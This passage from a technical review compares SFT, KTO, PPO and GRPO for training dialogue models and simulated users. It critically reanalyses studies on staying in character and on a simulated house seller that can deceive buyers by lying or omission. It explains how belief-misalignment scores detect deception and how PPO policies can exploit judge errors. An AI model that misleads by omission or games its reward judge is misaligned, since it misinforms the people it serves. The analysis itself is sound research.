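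*Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains models for social tasks such as negotiation, instead calls scores for individual lines critical to stable training. *SocialRL* combines scores for individual lines with a score for the outcome. A reward model scores each line on six qualities, including progress towards the goal and consistency with the persona. The combined score for each line has a weight of 0.3, and the last line also receives the outcome score with a weight of 1. Removing the scores for individual lines did more harm than removing any other part of the design that the researchers tested.

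However, scores for whole conversations may be more accurate. In a check of 100 conversations from *SocialRL*, scores for individual lines had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, while scores given at the end for the goal and the relationship had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. A developer may therefore have to accept less reliable scores to get more frequent ones.

It is unclear how much PPO's gains in the persona study depended on crediting each line for its effect on later ones. The main text describes PPO generating and scoring full dialogues. But in the training data described in the appendix, the task is to write the next line after a given history, so PPO may instead have written only one new line after a recorded conversation. In that case, no later line could affect the advantage. The paper also doesn't report the discount or λ. PPO's gains could therefore come mostly from correcting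 lines one at a time.

### What PPO takes for granted

PPO needs a scorer throughout training, and it must score every new line within seconds. In practice, the scorer has to be a program or another model. KTO's labels can come from a slow or expensive process that runs once, such as a panel of clinicians.

The scorer also has to stay accurate on replies unlike any it has rated before. A judge's mistakes affect KTO only through the recorded lines, but during PPO the model can generate more replies like the wrongly accepted ones, and rewarding those makes them more common. The persona study's human check partly covers this risk, since 30 of its 75 questions used lines from the fine-tuned models. But the paper doesn't separately report how often the judge agreed with people on those lines, and a policy can keep changing after any such check.

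The last assumption is that the simulated partner reacts as the real one would. If it doesn't, that affects which situations the policy encounters and sometimes the reward. Belief misalignment, for example, depends on how the listener updates its beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overstates deception if the listener updates too much on minor cues and understates it if the listener updates too little.

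Simulated customers can also be too well informed. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that tests of tool-using agents usually give the simulated user the full details of the task, which real users often lack or leave out. The study also trained agents on simulated users with information removed, alone or mixed with well-informed ones, but this training did not make the agents better at serving less-informed users.

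*RLVER* found something similar with a more reserved user, who accepted 33% of the model's strategies, compared with 52% for the ordinary user. The version of the model that thinks before it replies scored 66.4 after training with the reserved user and 79.2 after training with the ordinary one. Even when tested with the reserved user, it scored lower if it had trained with that user (44.7 against 59.6). The researchers suggest that a user who reveals little gives a weak model too few successes to learn from. Training with a realistic user may therefore work poorly, at least at the start.

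### Machinery and settings

PPO keeps several models running at once:

| Part | Job | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, or actor | Writes the lines | Yes |
| Value model, or critic | Predicts future reward | Yes |
| Reference model | Provides probabilities for the penalty | No |
| Reward server | Scores the new lines | No |
| Conversation partner | Plays the therapist, teacher or buyer | No |

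A separate program usually generates the text, using a copy of the policy that it has to refresh after each cycle. In the persona study, the judge on the reward server was nearly nine times the size of the policy. The judge used two GPUs, and the policy, value model and text generator together also needed one H200 or three H100s.

The persona study doesn't list its PPO settings, but the deception study, which uses the same software, does. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the value model's was 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 18 times as high. A higher rate makes sense for the value model because it has to keep up with a policy whose results are changing. The same table also covers KTO, although KTO has no value model.

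Prompts in the deception study could be up to 1,024 tokens long, which suited its house-showing conversations, which averaged about 12 lines. A 60-line therapy session at 30 tokens per line would take 1,800 tokens, so a developer who copied the limit could cut off the persona or early history without noticing.

Other dialogue projects use different values. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.001. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), which trains characters for an online game, uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The algorithms and rewards also differ, so these numbers are starting points for tests, not recommendations.

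### REINFORCE and GRPO

The value model predicts the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that estimates of how to improve a policy vary a lot from one sample to the next, and that these predictions reduce the variation. Developers remove the value model more often than any other part. *TSR* (2026) describes training it as resource-intensive and potentially unstable.

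REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest alternative to PPO. It maximises the average of log π_θ(a | s) × A, without a ratio or clipping. The advantage A can be the reward minus a simple average, such as the batch mean. Reusing a batch is risky without clipping, so the policy ideally generates new text for every update. REINFORCE is one of the methods in the deception study.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value model with a comparison between several attempts. For dialogue, the policy holds G conversations from the same starting point. If R_i is the score of conversation i, its advantage is

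A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four conversations with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Their advantages are 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be 0 and the group would provide no learning signal for the policy.

The plain version gives every line in a conversation the same advantage. *MUSE* (2026), which trains simulated users in Chinese, scores each of the user's lines but averages the scores for the session. Suppose Nora's group has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Her conversation averages 0.67, so each of her three lines gets an advantage of −0.67, including the good second one.

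*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) keeps the differences between lines by comparing each line's own score with the group's mean. This would give Nora's lines +1, +1 and −4. The average is still −0.67, but the remark about Lisbon now becomes more likely. Plain GRPO makes that remark less likely only because it does the same to everything in the conversation, while this version does not account for the remark's later effect.

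A group average is also a poor standard for comparison once conversations take different directions. The third line of a calm conversation and the third line of a quarrel have little in common. *SocialRL* derives the noise that this adds to each update, under simplifying assumptions:

extra noise = Σ E[‖U_m‖² × (V(s_m) − b_m)²], summed over the lines m

U_m is the direction that makes line m more likely, V(s_m) is the true expected reward at that point, and b_m is the estimate of that reward based on the group average. Before Nora's third line, the true expected reward is 0.3 but the estimate is 0.8, so the squared gap is 0.25. But the argument assumes that PPO has a perfect value model, and a badly trained one would add its own errors.

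In the experiment that accompanies the derivation, multi-turn PPO reached 9.9 percentage points more goals than multi-turn GRPO with the same rewards. This covered one 7-billion-parameter model talking to GPT-5.5. The comparison in *RLVER*, with scores out of 100, has a mixed result:

| | Thinks before replying | Replies directly |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.2 | 61.7 |
| GRPO | 72.0 | 68.3 |

PPO did better with thinking, while GRPO did better without it. PPO without thinking became unstable during training and lost much of what it had gained. However, GRPO with thinking reached the highest score at any point, 83.8 on a sample of 30 test conversations. Small changes to the set-up can evidently change which of the two methods scores higher.

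By 2026, GRPO had become a common choice for training dialogue models and user simulators. *MUSE*, *Profile-Driven User Simulation* and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* all use it. So does *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains a user simulator, freezes it and then trains an agent against it. *SocialRL* describes *Sotopia-RL* as GRPO applied to one line at a time. PPO is still used, for example in *SocialRL*.

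Much recent work on GRPO tries to recover the finer credit that a value model can provide. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* adds credit based on the simulated user's immediate reaction. *MIMESIS* turns the simulated user's private thoughts into feedback on individual replies. *Not Every User Says It All* has the agent write a short description of its current state, then compares turns with matching descriptions, because two open-ended conversations rarely have identical wording. Neither study by Abdulhai and colleagues includes GRPO, so they can't show whether PPO's value model was worth training for their tasks.

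## The three methods compared on staying in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained separate models for three roles (chat partner, student and patient). For each role, they ran SFT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using all the generated lines, then trained the result further with either KTO or PPO. Each fine-tuned model then had 40 new conversations, based on 10 personas and four lengths (10, 20, 40 and 60 lines). The table gives the average prompt-to-line consistency, the share of the speaker's lines that fit the persona, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard deviation between conversations is in brackets.

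| Role | Original Llama | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 (0.249) | 0.980 (0.042) | 0.968 (0.062) | 0.981 (0.041) |
| Student | 0.824 (0.132) | 0.826 (0.296) | 0.585 (0.285) | 0.994 (0.025) |
| Patient | 0.657 (0.207) | 0.561 (0.305) | 0.339 (0.242) | 0.904 (0.154) |

PPO scores highest in every role, but only barely above SFT as a chat partner. KTO also does well as a chat partner, but as a student or a patient it contradicts its persona far more often than Llama did before this fine-tuning.

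### What each stage of training added

The fairest way to judge KTO and PPO is by how far they moved from the SFT model.

| Role | SFT compared with the original | KTO compared with SFT | PPO compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | +0.361 | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Student | +0.002 | −0.241 | +0.168 |
| Patient | −0.096 | −0.222 | +0.343 |

SFT accounts for almost the whole improvement in the chats. The number of rejected lines after SFT and PPO can be estimated from the published scores. The tested speaker has five lines in a 10-line conversation, so 50 across ten conversations. If one of those 50 were rejected, the average would be 0.98 and the standard deviation 0.06, which are the published values for both methods. The same reasoning for the longer chats gives about 12 rejected lines out of 650 after SFT and 11 after PPO.

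On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to say that reinforcement learning is far better than SFT when a role needs stable behaviour, as in lessons and therapy, and not just factual accuracy, as in chats. This is plausible because the personas differ. A chat persona is a life story with towns, jobs and relatives, so a model that learns to take its facts from the story will usually be judged to have stayed in character. A patient has to show a condition through what she says, under instructions not to recite it.

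The student's average score hardly changed after SFT, but the standard deviation more than doubled. If five of every six lessons scored 0.95 and the sixth scored 0.2, the average would be 0.825 and the standard deviation 0.28, close to the real figures. SFT may therefore have improved most lessons and made a few much worse.

PPO raised the patient's score from 0.561 to 0.904. This gain is larger than a comparison with the original Llama suggests, because SFT had first lowered the score.

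The comparison lacks filtered SFT, which would have used the judge's scores, as KTO and PPO did. Without it, we cannot tell how much of PPO's advantage comes from having scores at all. *PersonaArena* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It ranked role-play transcripts from several models, kept the best 50 and cut them into 1,228 training examples. It reports that SFT on these examples made Qwen3-8B better at playing personas it had not seen, and that the fine-tuned model beat the much stronger GPT-4.1 on three measures. The paper also tested DPO, but not KTO or PPO.

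### Scores by length

A simulated patient is of little use if it stays in character for five lines but loses the role over the next 25. The scores at each length show where this happens.

| Role | Lines | Original Llama | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 10 | 0.488 | 0.980 | – | 0.980 |
| | 20 | 0.609 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| | 40 | 0.665 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| | 60 | 0.714 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.993 |
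| Student | 10 | 0.848 | 0.760 | 0.540 | 0.990 |
| | 20 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.510 | 1.000 |
| | 40 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.497 | 0.997 |
| | 60 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.627 | 0.990 |
| Patient | 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| | 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| | 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| | 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

Drift is clearest in therapy. In the 60-line sessions, about 250 of the KTO patient's 300 lines failed. Abdulhai and colleagues write that PPO's consistency stays stable or improves as conversations get longer. That is true of the chats and lessons, but in therapy the PPO patient's consistency fell from 0.953 to 0.877. With around ten conversations at each length, that drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be chance. The original Llama's consistency fell more than twice as much.

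The original model's scores rose with chat length, from 0.488 to 0.714. This is surprising, since *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One possible reason is that strangers exchange basic facts at the start. Ethan, the brewery worker who claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest, failed on his first two lines and passed on the next three, which were general remarks about conservation and community. Longer chats contain more remarks like these, so a score can rise because the speaker makes fewer claims that can be checked.

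KTO's chat average leaves out the 10-line conversations, for which the table has no value. Its four scores as a student average 0.544, although the main results give 0.585; both are poor. All the other averages match the main results.

### Where the 55% comes from

In the abstract of their 2025 NeurIPS paper, Abdulhai and colleagues write that their method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. That figure does not match the reduction in any of the three roles.

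When the model played a chat partner, PPO raised its consistency from 0.619 to 0.981, a relative increase of 58.5%. Inconsistency (1 minus consistency) fell from 0.381 to 0.019, a relative decrease of 95%.

| Role | Rise in consistency | Fall in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 58.5% | 95% |
| Student | 20.6% | 97% |
| Patient | 37.6% | 72% |

The left-hand percentages appear on the project page, and only the first is over 55%. If "over 55%" refers to the drop in inconsistency, it is true but greatly understates the drop. If it refers to the rise in consistency, it is true only for the best of the three roles, where SFT alone produced a rise of 58.3%.

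### Which differences could be chance?

The standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much the averages would vary if the researchers generated another set of conversations. For two models with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n conversations each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

For the patient, PPO beat SFT by 0.343. With 40 conversations per method, the standard error of the difference is √((0.154² + 0.305²)/40) = 0.054, so the difference is more than six standard errors. For the chat partner, the difference is 0.001 and the standard error is 0.009, so the two methods are indistinguishable.

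This calculation treats the 40 conversations as independent, but they share 10 personas. If one persona is hard to play, all the conversations based on it will probably score badly. The most cautious assumption is that conversations with the same persona add no information beyond the first, so n is 10. The standard error for the patient then doubles to 0.108, and PPO's lead is still about three times that.

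KTO's declines are less certain. Its scores are 0.241 and 0.222 lower than the SFT model's. Each drop is more than three and a half standard errors if all the conversations count, but slightly less than two on the cautious assumption. Chance is a less likely explanation because both drops are so large.

Neither calculation accounts for chance differences between training runs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in PPO, the replies the model generates. Researchers usually check the effect of these choices by repeating the training with different random seeds. Abdulhai and colleagues give one score per method and role, and their standard deviations describe variation between conversations, not between training runs. Repeating the training might have given KTO a higher score or PPO a lower one.

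Comparisons with the original Llama have two further problems. First, its averages and standard deviations are identical to those for Llama in the first pool of conversations, so they apparently do not come from the 40 new ones, and the personas it played may have been easier or harder. Second, the main text describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, while the training details in the appendix refer to Llama 3 8B. If the appendix is right, some of the difference between the original and the fine-tuned models may be a difference between the two releases. Neither problem affects the comparison of SFT, KTO and PPO with each other, provided that all three used the same version.

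### Why did KTO do so badly?

KTO ended well below the SFT model it started from, but only when playing a student or a patient. PPO improved on the same SFT model using scores from the same judge. The persona study contains no experiment on why the two methods differed, so every explanation is a hypothesis.

Wrong labels are a plausible cause. The judge rejected three of the five lines by Alex, the IT technician with imposter syndrome. In one rejected line, Alex says his father was a worrier who played down his own achievements, which nothing in the persona rules out. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) reports an extreme case of such false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 327 answers by simulated customers with their personas and flagged 20 as conflicts, but the researchers found no real contradiction in any of the 20. The model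 had often treated a detail missing from the persona as a conflict, or relied on unfounded assumptions about what such a person would enjoy.

Wrong labels don't explain KTO's result well. If most of the "bad" lines were actually good, training would have pushed the model away from good behaviour, but the model should still have scored well, because it was learning to avoid what the judge rejects and the same judge scored the finished models. Random errors in a minority of the labels would have weakened the training without changing its direction.

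YES has two opposite meanings in the printed transcripts. If the program that converted stored verdicts into KTO labels mishandled one of them, it would have reversed those labels and trained the model to be inconsistent. PPO could have avoided the error because it got its scores from a live server. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Abdulhai and colleagues state that they released their code and data, so anyone could check by comparing a few dozen labels with the lines they belong to.

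The balance of good and bad examples is another possible explanation. If the three source models contributed equally and the weights were at their defaults, the good examples outweighed the bad by about 2.2 to 1 in the lessons, 2.7 to 1 in therapy and 4.4 to 1 in the chats, all above the range recommended in *KTO*. KTO did best in the chats, where the imbalance was greatest, so too many good examples can't be the whole explanation. With few bad examples, KTO behaves much like further SFT, which worked very well in the chats. The harm may have come from the bad examples, which made up a larger share of the lessons and therapy sessions, but three roles are too few to establish such a pattern.

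KTO's reliance on recorded lines could explain why bad examples did harm. When KTO makes a recorded bad line rarer, the line that replaces it may be just as bad. For example, a simulated depressed patient may stop saying "I feel completely cured" and start saying "I haven't felt this good in years". PPO would have scored the new line, but KTO has no label for it. In addition, about two thirds of the recorded lines came from other models, so many of the labels probably concerned mistakes that Llama rarely made. This hypothesis fits the contrast between KTO and PPO best, but it doesn't predict how much harm to expect.

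In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used KTO under conditions that avoid two of these problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to negotiate with another copy of Qwen, for example over the price of second-hand goods or the division of camping supplies. In each of four rounds, the current model produced 400 new conversations and was then trained on them with KTO. Every line counted as desirable if its conversation ended in agreement and undesirable if it didn't. The researchers weighted the two groups to contribute about equally. Unlike the persona study, they did not run an SFT stage first, and they used the original Qwen as the reference model.

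KTO beat both SFT and PPO in all six negotiation tasks. The average score, which is higher for better and quicker deals, rose from 0.47 to 0.55 with KTO and to 0.48 with SFT, and stayed at 0.47 with PPO. KTO also beat both methods in all six tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Jiang and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain KTO's lead. However, their PPO made one pass over each recorded batch and collected no new conversations during the update, so it lacked much of what may have helped PPO in the persona study.

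These results show that KTO can work on a model's own conversations. They can't show which difference mattered, because the task, the labels, the weights and the source of the text all changed together. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) found an even larger gap in KTO's favour. On one measure of how well it used software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87.6 with KTO and 13.2 with PPO. The researchers blame the reward model they trained for PPO, which worked on its training data but gave high scores to unfamiliar bad responses. The persona study used a ready-made judge for PPO instead. Which method fails seems to depend heavily on where its labels or scores come from.

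Three more KTO runs from the same SFT model could help narrow the question down: one with hand-checked labels, one with balanced weights, and one with only Llama's own lines. If none of them helped, the natural next test would be a fourth run with fresh lines.

### Training and testing with the same judge

PPO's reward and the final test used the same measure, scored by the same judge. A high PPO score therefore shows that training succeeded in raising the reward. There is little separate evidence on whether anyone else would find the characters more convincing.

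Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings support PPO's improvement, but their paper gives no side-by-side human scores for PPO, SFT and KTO. They also planned to measure line-to-line and Q&A consistency in the new conversations, which would have been a useful check because PPO was not trained on those measures. However, the results tables for the fine-tuned models contain only prompt-to-line scores.

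It is also unclear whether the training data included the 10 test personas. The study had only 27 learning styles for about 1,200 lessons, so the training data almost certainly covered all of them unless the researchers held some back. The paper describes the test conversations, but not the personas, as new. The PPO model may have learned to play these characters well without learning to play unfamiliar ones.

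It would also help to measure whether characters behave as they describe themselves. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the simulated person fill in a personality questionnaire, then choose between options in 30 situations and write answers to 18 open questions. The score is the correlation between the character's self-description and its behaviour in those choices and answers, across six traits such as assertiveness and respectfulness.

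They tested this on 75 well-known people and fictional characters. The correlation was 0.74 when the model had only raw dialogue to work from and 0.92 when its prompt stated the character's traits. The different kinds of prompt ranked in the same order when the researchers compared behaviour with personality ratings from an online community. Zhang and colleagues argue that many consistency checks confirm only surface facts such as a name or an occupation, not the preferences that determine how someone reacts. A model playing Ethan could pass such a check by mentioning Wisconsin while behaving like any other friendly chatbot. Their own measure relies on three profiles that all come from the same model, and the researchers state that agreement between them does not prove a resemblance to real people.

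### The quality of PPO's conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the PPO models for more than consistency, but they did not give the SFT or KTO models the same tests.

On AlpacaEval 2, the general instruction-following test, the PPO model was almost level with the original Llama after adjusting for length. Before the adjustment, PPO's win rate was 21.84%, about a point below the original's, and its replies were about 3% longer. The table has only one row for PPO although there were three roles, so it is unclear which model the researchers tested. The adjusted and unadjusted rates are identical for the original Llama and both larger Llama models, but not for any other model, which suggests that someone copied one column into the other. Either way, the difference between PPO and the original is small. The test uses single instructions, so it doesn't measure how the models handle long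 conversations.

The researchers had gpt-4o-mini rate a sample of the conversations on a five-point scale, using a list of qualities from earlier work on chatbots. They then converted the ratings to percentages.

| Quality | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Coherence | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Consistency of goals | 96% | 85% | 80% |
| Quality of the persona | 92% | 80% | 65% |
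| Understanding of the partner | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| Engagement | 84% | 80% | 50% |
| Relevance | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 50% | 55% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |
| Recovery from errors | 72% | 60% | 50% |
| Variety of strategies | 68% | 70% | 50% |
| Clarifying questions | 68% | 35% | 75% |

The patient does worst on most of the list, even though 90% of its lines fit the persona. Some low ratings may not be faults, because the list was made for chatbots, which should give plenty of information, and a guarded patient may have good reasons to reveal little. The student's 35% for clarifying questions is a more serious weakness, since several of the learning styles depend on asking the teacher for something. The patient's 50% for coherence is also hard to explain as staying in character.

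PPO may not have caused these problems. The study has no ratings for the original Llama, which might have done as badly or worse. The sample was also tiny. The paper reports 10 conversations per role, but the percentages for the chats are all multiples of four and the remaining percentages are all multiples of five, a pattern that four or five conversations would produce but ten almost never would.

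Still, one would expect these ratings from a patient that passes the judge by repeating the same few symptoms whatever the therapist says. Rating the SFT and original models in the same way would show whether PPO made the patient behave more like this.

### What the training cost

Multiplying each reported time by the number of GPUs used gives these GPU-hours for a single role.

| Stage | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
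|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring 1,200 conversations | 2–3 days | 2 | 96–144 |
| SFT | 30 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| KTO | 5 hours | 2 | 10 |
| PPO | 10 hours | 3 H200s or 5 H100s | 30 or 50 |

PPO's own training took 30 to 50 times as many GPU-hours as SFT, but producing the data took far more than any of the training. With the data included, SFT takes 97–145 GPU-hours, SFT followed by KTO takes 107–155, and SFT followed by PPO takes 127–195, about a third more than SFT alone. Adding PPO made the model much better at staying in character in therapy, but hardly any better in the chats.

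The gap is actually somewhat wider, because the data figure includes the judge's scoring for two of the consistency measures, and plain SFT doesn't need scores. The paper does not report generation and scoring separately. The GPU counts for SFT and KTO are minimums, and an H200 does more work in an hour than an H100.

Doing everything once for all three roles would take 411 to 615 GPU-hours. Repeating PPO with two more seeds in every role would add 180 to 300. The three KTO runs on existing data would add about 30 per role, no more than the lower estimate for a single PPO run.

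### Is more consistency more realistic?

Several studies from 2026 build or test simulated people, but none repeats the comparison of SFT, KTO and PPO on assigned characters. Their results are more relevant to the goal of the training than to the choice of method.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients' answers to clinical questionnaires with those of real respondents, and finds the simulated answers too consistent. It also cites a study of simulated patients with eating disorders whose scores clustered at the top of the scale and no longer ranked the cases correctly by severity. A trainee who practised only with such patients could learn to expect every symptom to be obvious. This matters because practising with simulated patients seems to work. In a randomised study cited in the same paper, more than 90 novice counsellors improved their skills with simulated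 clients.

*Eval4Sim* (2026) compares ten collections of simulated conversations with conversations between people playing assigned personas. No simulator resembled the human conversations in every respect. Several were too regular in how one line followed another, and improving one quality could make a simulator less human in others. By this standard, the PPO student's 0.994 may be too high, but nobody has measured how often a person playing the same student would fail the judge's test.

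Experts can also disagree with a judge's scores. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test for simulated patients with depression, cites a 2024 study in which language models' fidelity scores moved in the opposite direction to experts' ratings. *PSI-Bench* instead compares simulated patients' conversations with those of real people with depression, and it checked its results with 20 mental health professionals. The same test could rank the SFT, KTO and PPO patients differently.

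*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* uses a different reward. Its judge gives a high score when a reply could pass for a real user's, given what that user said earlier in the conversation and in previous ones. This training did better than the study's two alternatives in evaluations by both language models and people. The method needs records of real users, which the persona study deliberately avoided.

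*MIMESIS* trains a user simulator on human conversations and with reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. It then tests how useful the simulator is as a training partner by comparing agents trained against it in eight environments with agents trained against GPT-5.5. The agents trained with the 9-billion-parameter simulator did better with all nine of the other models that played users in the final test. An equivalent test for the persona study would be to train therapists or teachers against the SFT, KTO and PPO models and see which became most skilled with partners they had never met.

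## The three methods compared on honesty, task success and reply quality

The deception study by Abdulhai and colleagues measures honesty instead of consistency. Its simulated seller wants a buyer to come and see a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. The buyer has a preference about each of these five features, and the house never matches them all, so the seller can gain by lying or changing the subject. The buyer isn't told to be suspicious. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the study under another title, *Deception in Dialogue*.

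### Belief misalignment

Let φ be the true facts, written as five ones and zeros, with 1 for a feature the house has. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the buyer's beliefs in the same form. Call these b₀ before the seller has spoken and b_n after the seller's n-th and last reply. Belief misalignment is

(1/n) × (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

where ‖φ − b‖ is the number of features the buyer is wrong about. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth, and a negative score means closer to it.

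In one of the paper's worked examples, the buyer initially assumes the house has all five features, but it has no garage or basement.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real house | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Buyer at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
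| Third update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The seller tells the truth throughout, and the number of wrong beliefs falls from two to none over three updates, so the score is −2/3, or −0.67.

Even this simple case contains an error. The seller's first reply describes the neighbourhood as very quiet, but after the second reply the model estimates that the buyer believes the opposite. The buyer had just said they would prefer a neighbourhood that isn't quiet, so the model seems to have treated this preference as a belief. The example also counts one more update than there are replies. The seller speaks only twice in the printed conversation, and dividing by two would give −1. The paper's charity and nutrition examples have the same extra update, which matters most in short conversations.

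Dividing by the number of replies makes the score depend on speed. A seller who corrects two mistakes in two replies scores −1, while one who takes four replies scores −0.5. The score also depends on the buyer's initial beliefs, since an honest seller can't improve the beliefs of a buyer who is already right about everything.

The main advantage of belief misalignment is that it can detect deception by omission. In the charity example, a fundraiser talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya but never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. A judge that checks each line for deception finds none, but the donor goes from two wrong beliefs to four, which gives a belief misalignment score of 0.25.

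To test the belief misalignment measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The conversations came from four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and dividing a set of objects. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788. The next best measure, which adds up all changes in the listener's beliefs, whether toward the truth or away from it, reached 0.738, and counting false statements reached 0.609. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's lead over the second-best measure could be chance, though its lead over counting false statements is more convincing.

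### What each method did to the seller

As in the persona study, the researchers applied SFT first, then KTO or reinforcement learning. They trained on about 9,700 examples and held back another 2,400 for testing. They labelled the KTO data in three ways, favouring high reward, low deception or both. They trained the REINFORCE and PPO models only to reduce belief misalignment. This table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

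| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction tuning | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.52 (0.21) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.49 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.21) |
| SFT | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.52 (0.21) |
| Filtered SFT | 0.25 (0.22) | 0.52 (0.15) |
| KTO for reward | 0.44 (0.22) | 0.40 (0.26) |
| KTO against deception | 0.28 (0.20) | 0.39 (0.27) |
| KTO for both | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.41 (0.26) |
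| REINFORCE against deception | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.41 (0.23) |
| PPO against deception | 0.11 (0.21) | 0.40 (0.26) |

PPO has the lowest misalignment by a wide margin. Its misalignment is 77.6% lower than that of Llama 3 8B Instruct (the comparison reported in the abstract), 70% lower than that of the SFT model, and 56% lower than that of filtered SFT. REINFORCE, the simpler method, achieved about two thirds of PPO's improvement over SFT.

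These percentages are hard to interpret because the published scores are on a different scale from the formula. Raw scores in the house task run from about −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear, a buyer whose beliefs became neither more nor less accurate would score 0.67. The instruct model's 0.49 would then be a raw score of −0.27, and PPO's 0.11 would be −0.84. On this reading, both sellers left the average buyer better informed, the PPO seller corrected about 0.57 more beliefs per reply, and the 77.6% is not the share of lies that training removed.

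The seller may also have memorised the facts about one house instead of learning to be honest. The appendix gives a single list of five true facts for the house task and describes them as fixed, while the buyer's wishes vary across all 32 combinations. If all the training conversations were about the same house, a seller could score well while ignoring the facts in its prompt. However, the worked example uses exactly the opposite facts, so there may have been more than one house. Testing the PPO seller on houses with new combinations of features would show whether it relies on the facts in its prompt.

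Abdulhai and colleagues also tried prompting two larger models to be honest. Gemma 2 27B improved from 0.40 to 0.33, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama worsened from 0.68 to 0.75. Prompting was therefore unreliable, and even Gemma's 0.33 was much worse than PPO's 0.11.

### The cost in task performance

In the paper's own table, PPO's reward is 0.40, about a quarter below the instruct model's 0.53. This contradicts the paper's claim that PPO reduced deception "without significant sacrifice to task performance". Given the published standard deviations, 30 conversations per model would be enough to make the drop in reward larger than two standard errors.

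The drop's meaning for the seller is less clear, because the paper doesn't describe how reward is calculated in the house task. Only 19% of the house conversations in the original pool ended in agreement, yet their average reward was 0.53, so reward can't just be the share of buyers who agree to come.

In the table, filtered SFT has about half the misalignment of the instruct model and almost the same reward. All five models trained with KTO, REINFORCE or PPO have a reward between 0.39 and 0.41, whatever they were trained to do. Even the KTO model trained for reward scored only 0.40, well below the untrained models, and it misled buyers more than the SFT model did. Honesty should lower a seller's reward, because a buyer who needs a garage has no reason to visit a house without one, but that doesn't explain these results. Something else about the second stage of training, with KTO, REINFORCE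 or PPO, probably lowered the reward. The sellers' replies may have become shorter or less persuasive in general, but the paper has no ratings of their quality.

The most useful missing experiment is PPO training with a reward for both honesty and task success. The paper's methods section describes such a reward, but the results cover only PPO trained against deception. KTO training for both goals was no more successful than KTO training against deception alone.

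Filtered SFT did better than all three KTO models on both measures, although its misalignment was only slightly lower than that of the most honest one (0.25 against 0.28). PPO's misalignment is 0.14 lower than filtered SFT's, but its reward is also 0.12 lower, so the choice between them depends on the developer's priorities. For a chatbot that gives medical or financial advice, the extra honesty may be worth the lower reward. Still, it makes sense to try filtered SFT first because it takes far fewer resources. The paper doesn't describe its filter, so a developer would have to find a suitable threshold by experiment.

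Each method had only one training run, as in the persona study. People rated conversations generated by existing models, so it is unknown whether they would find the PPO seller as honest as its score suggests.

### Customer service and user feedback

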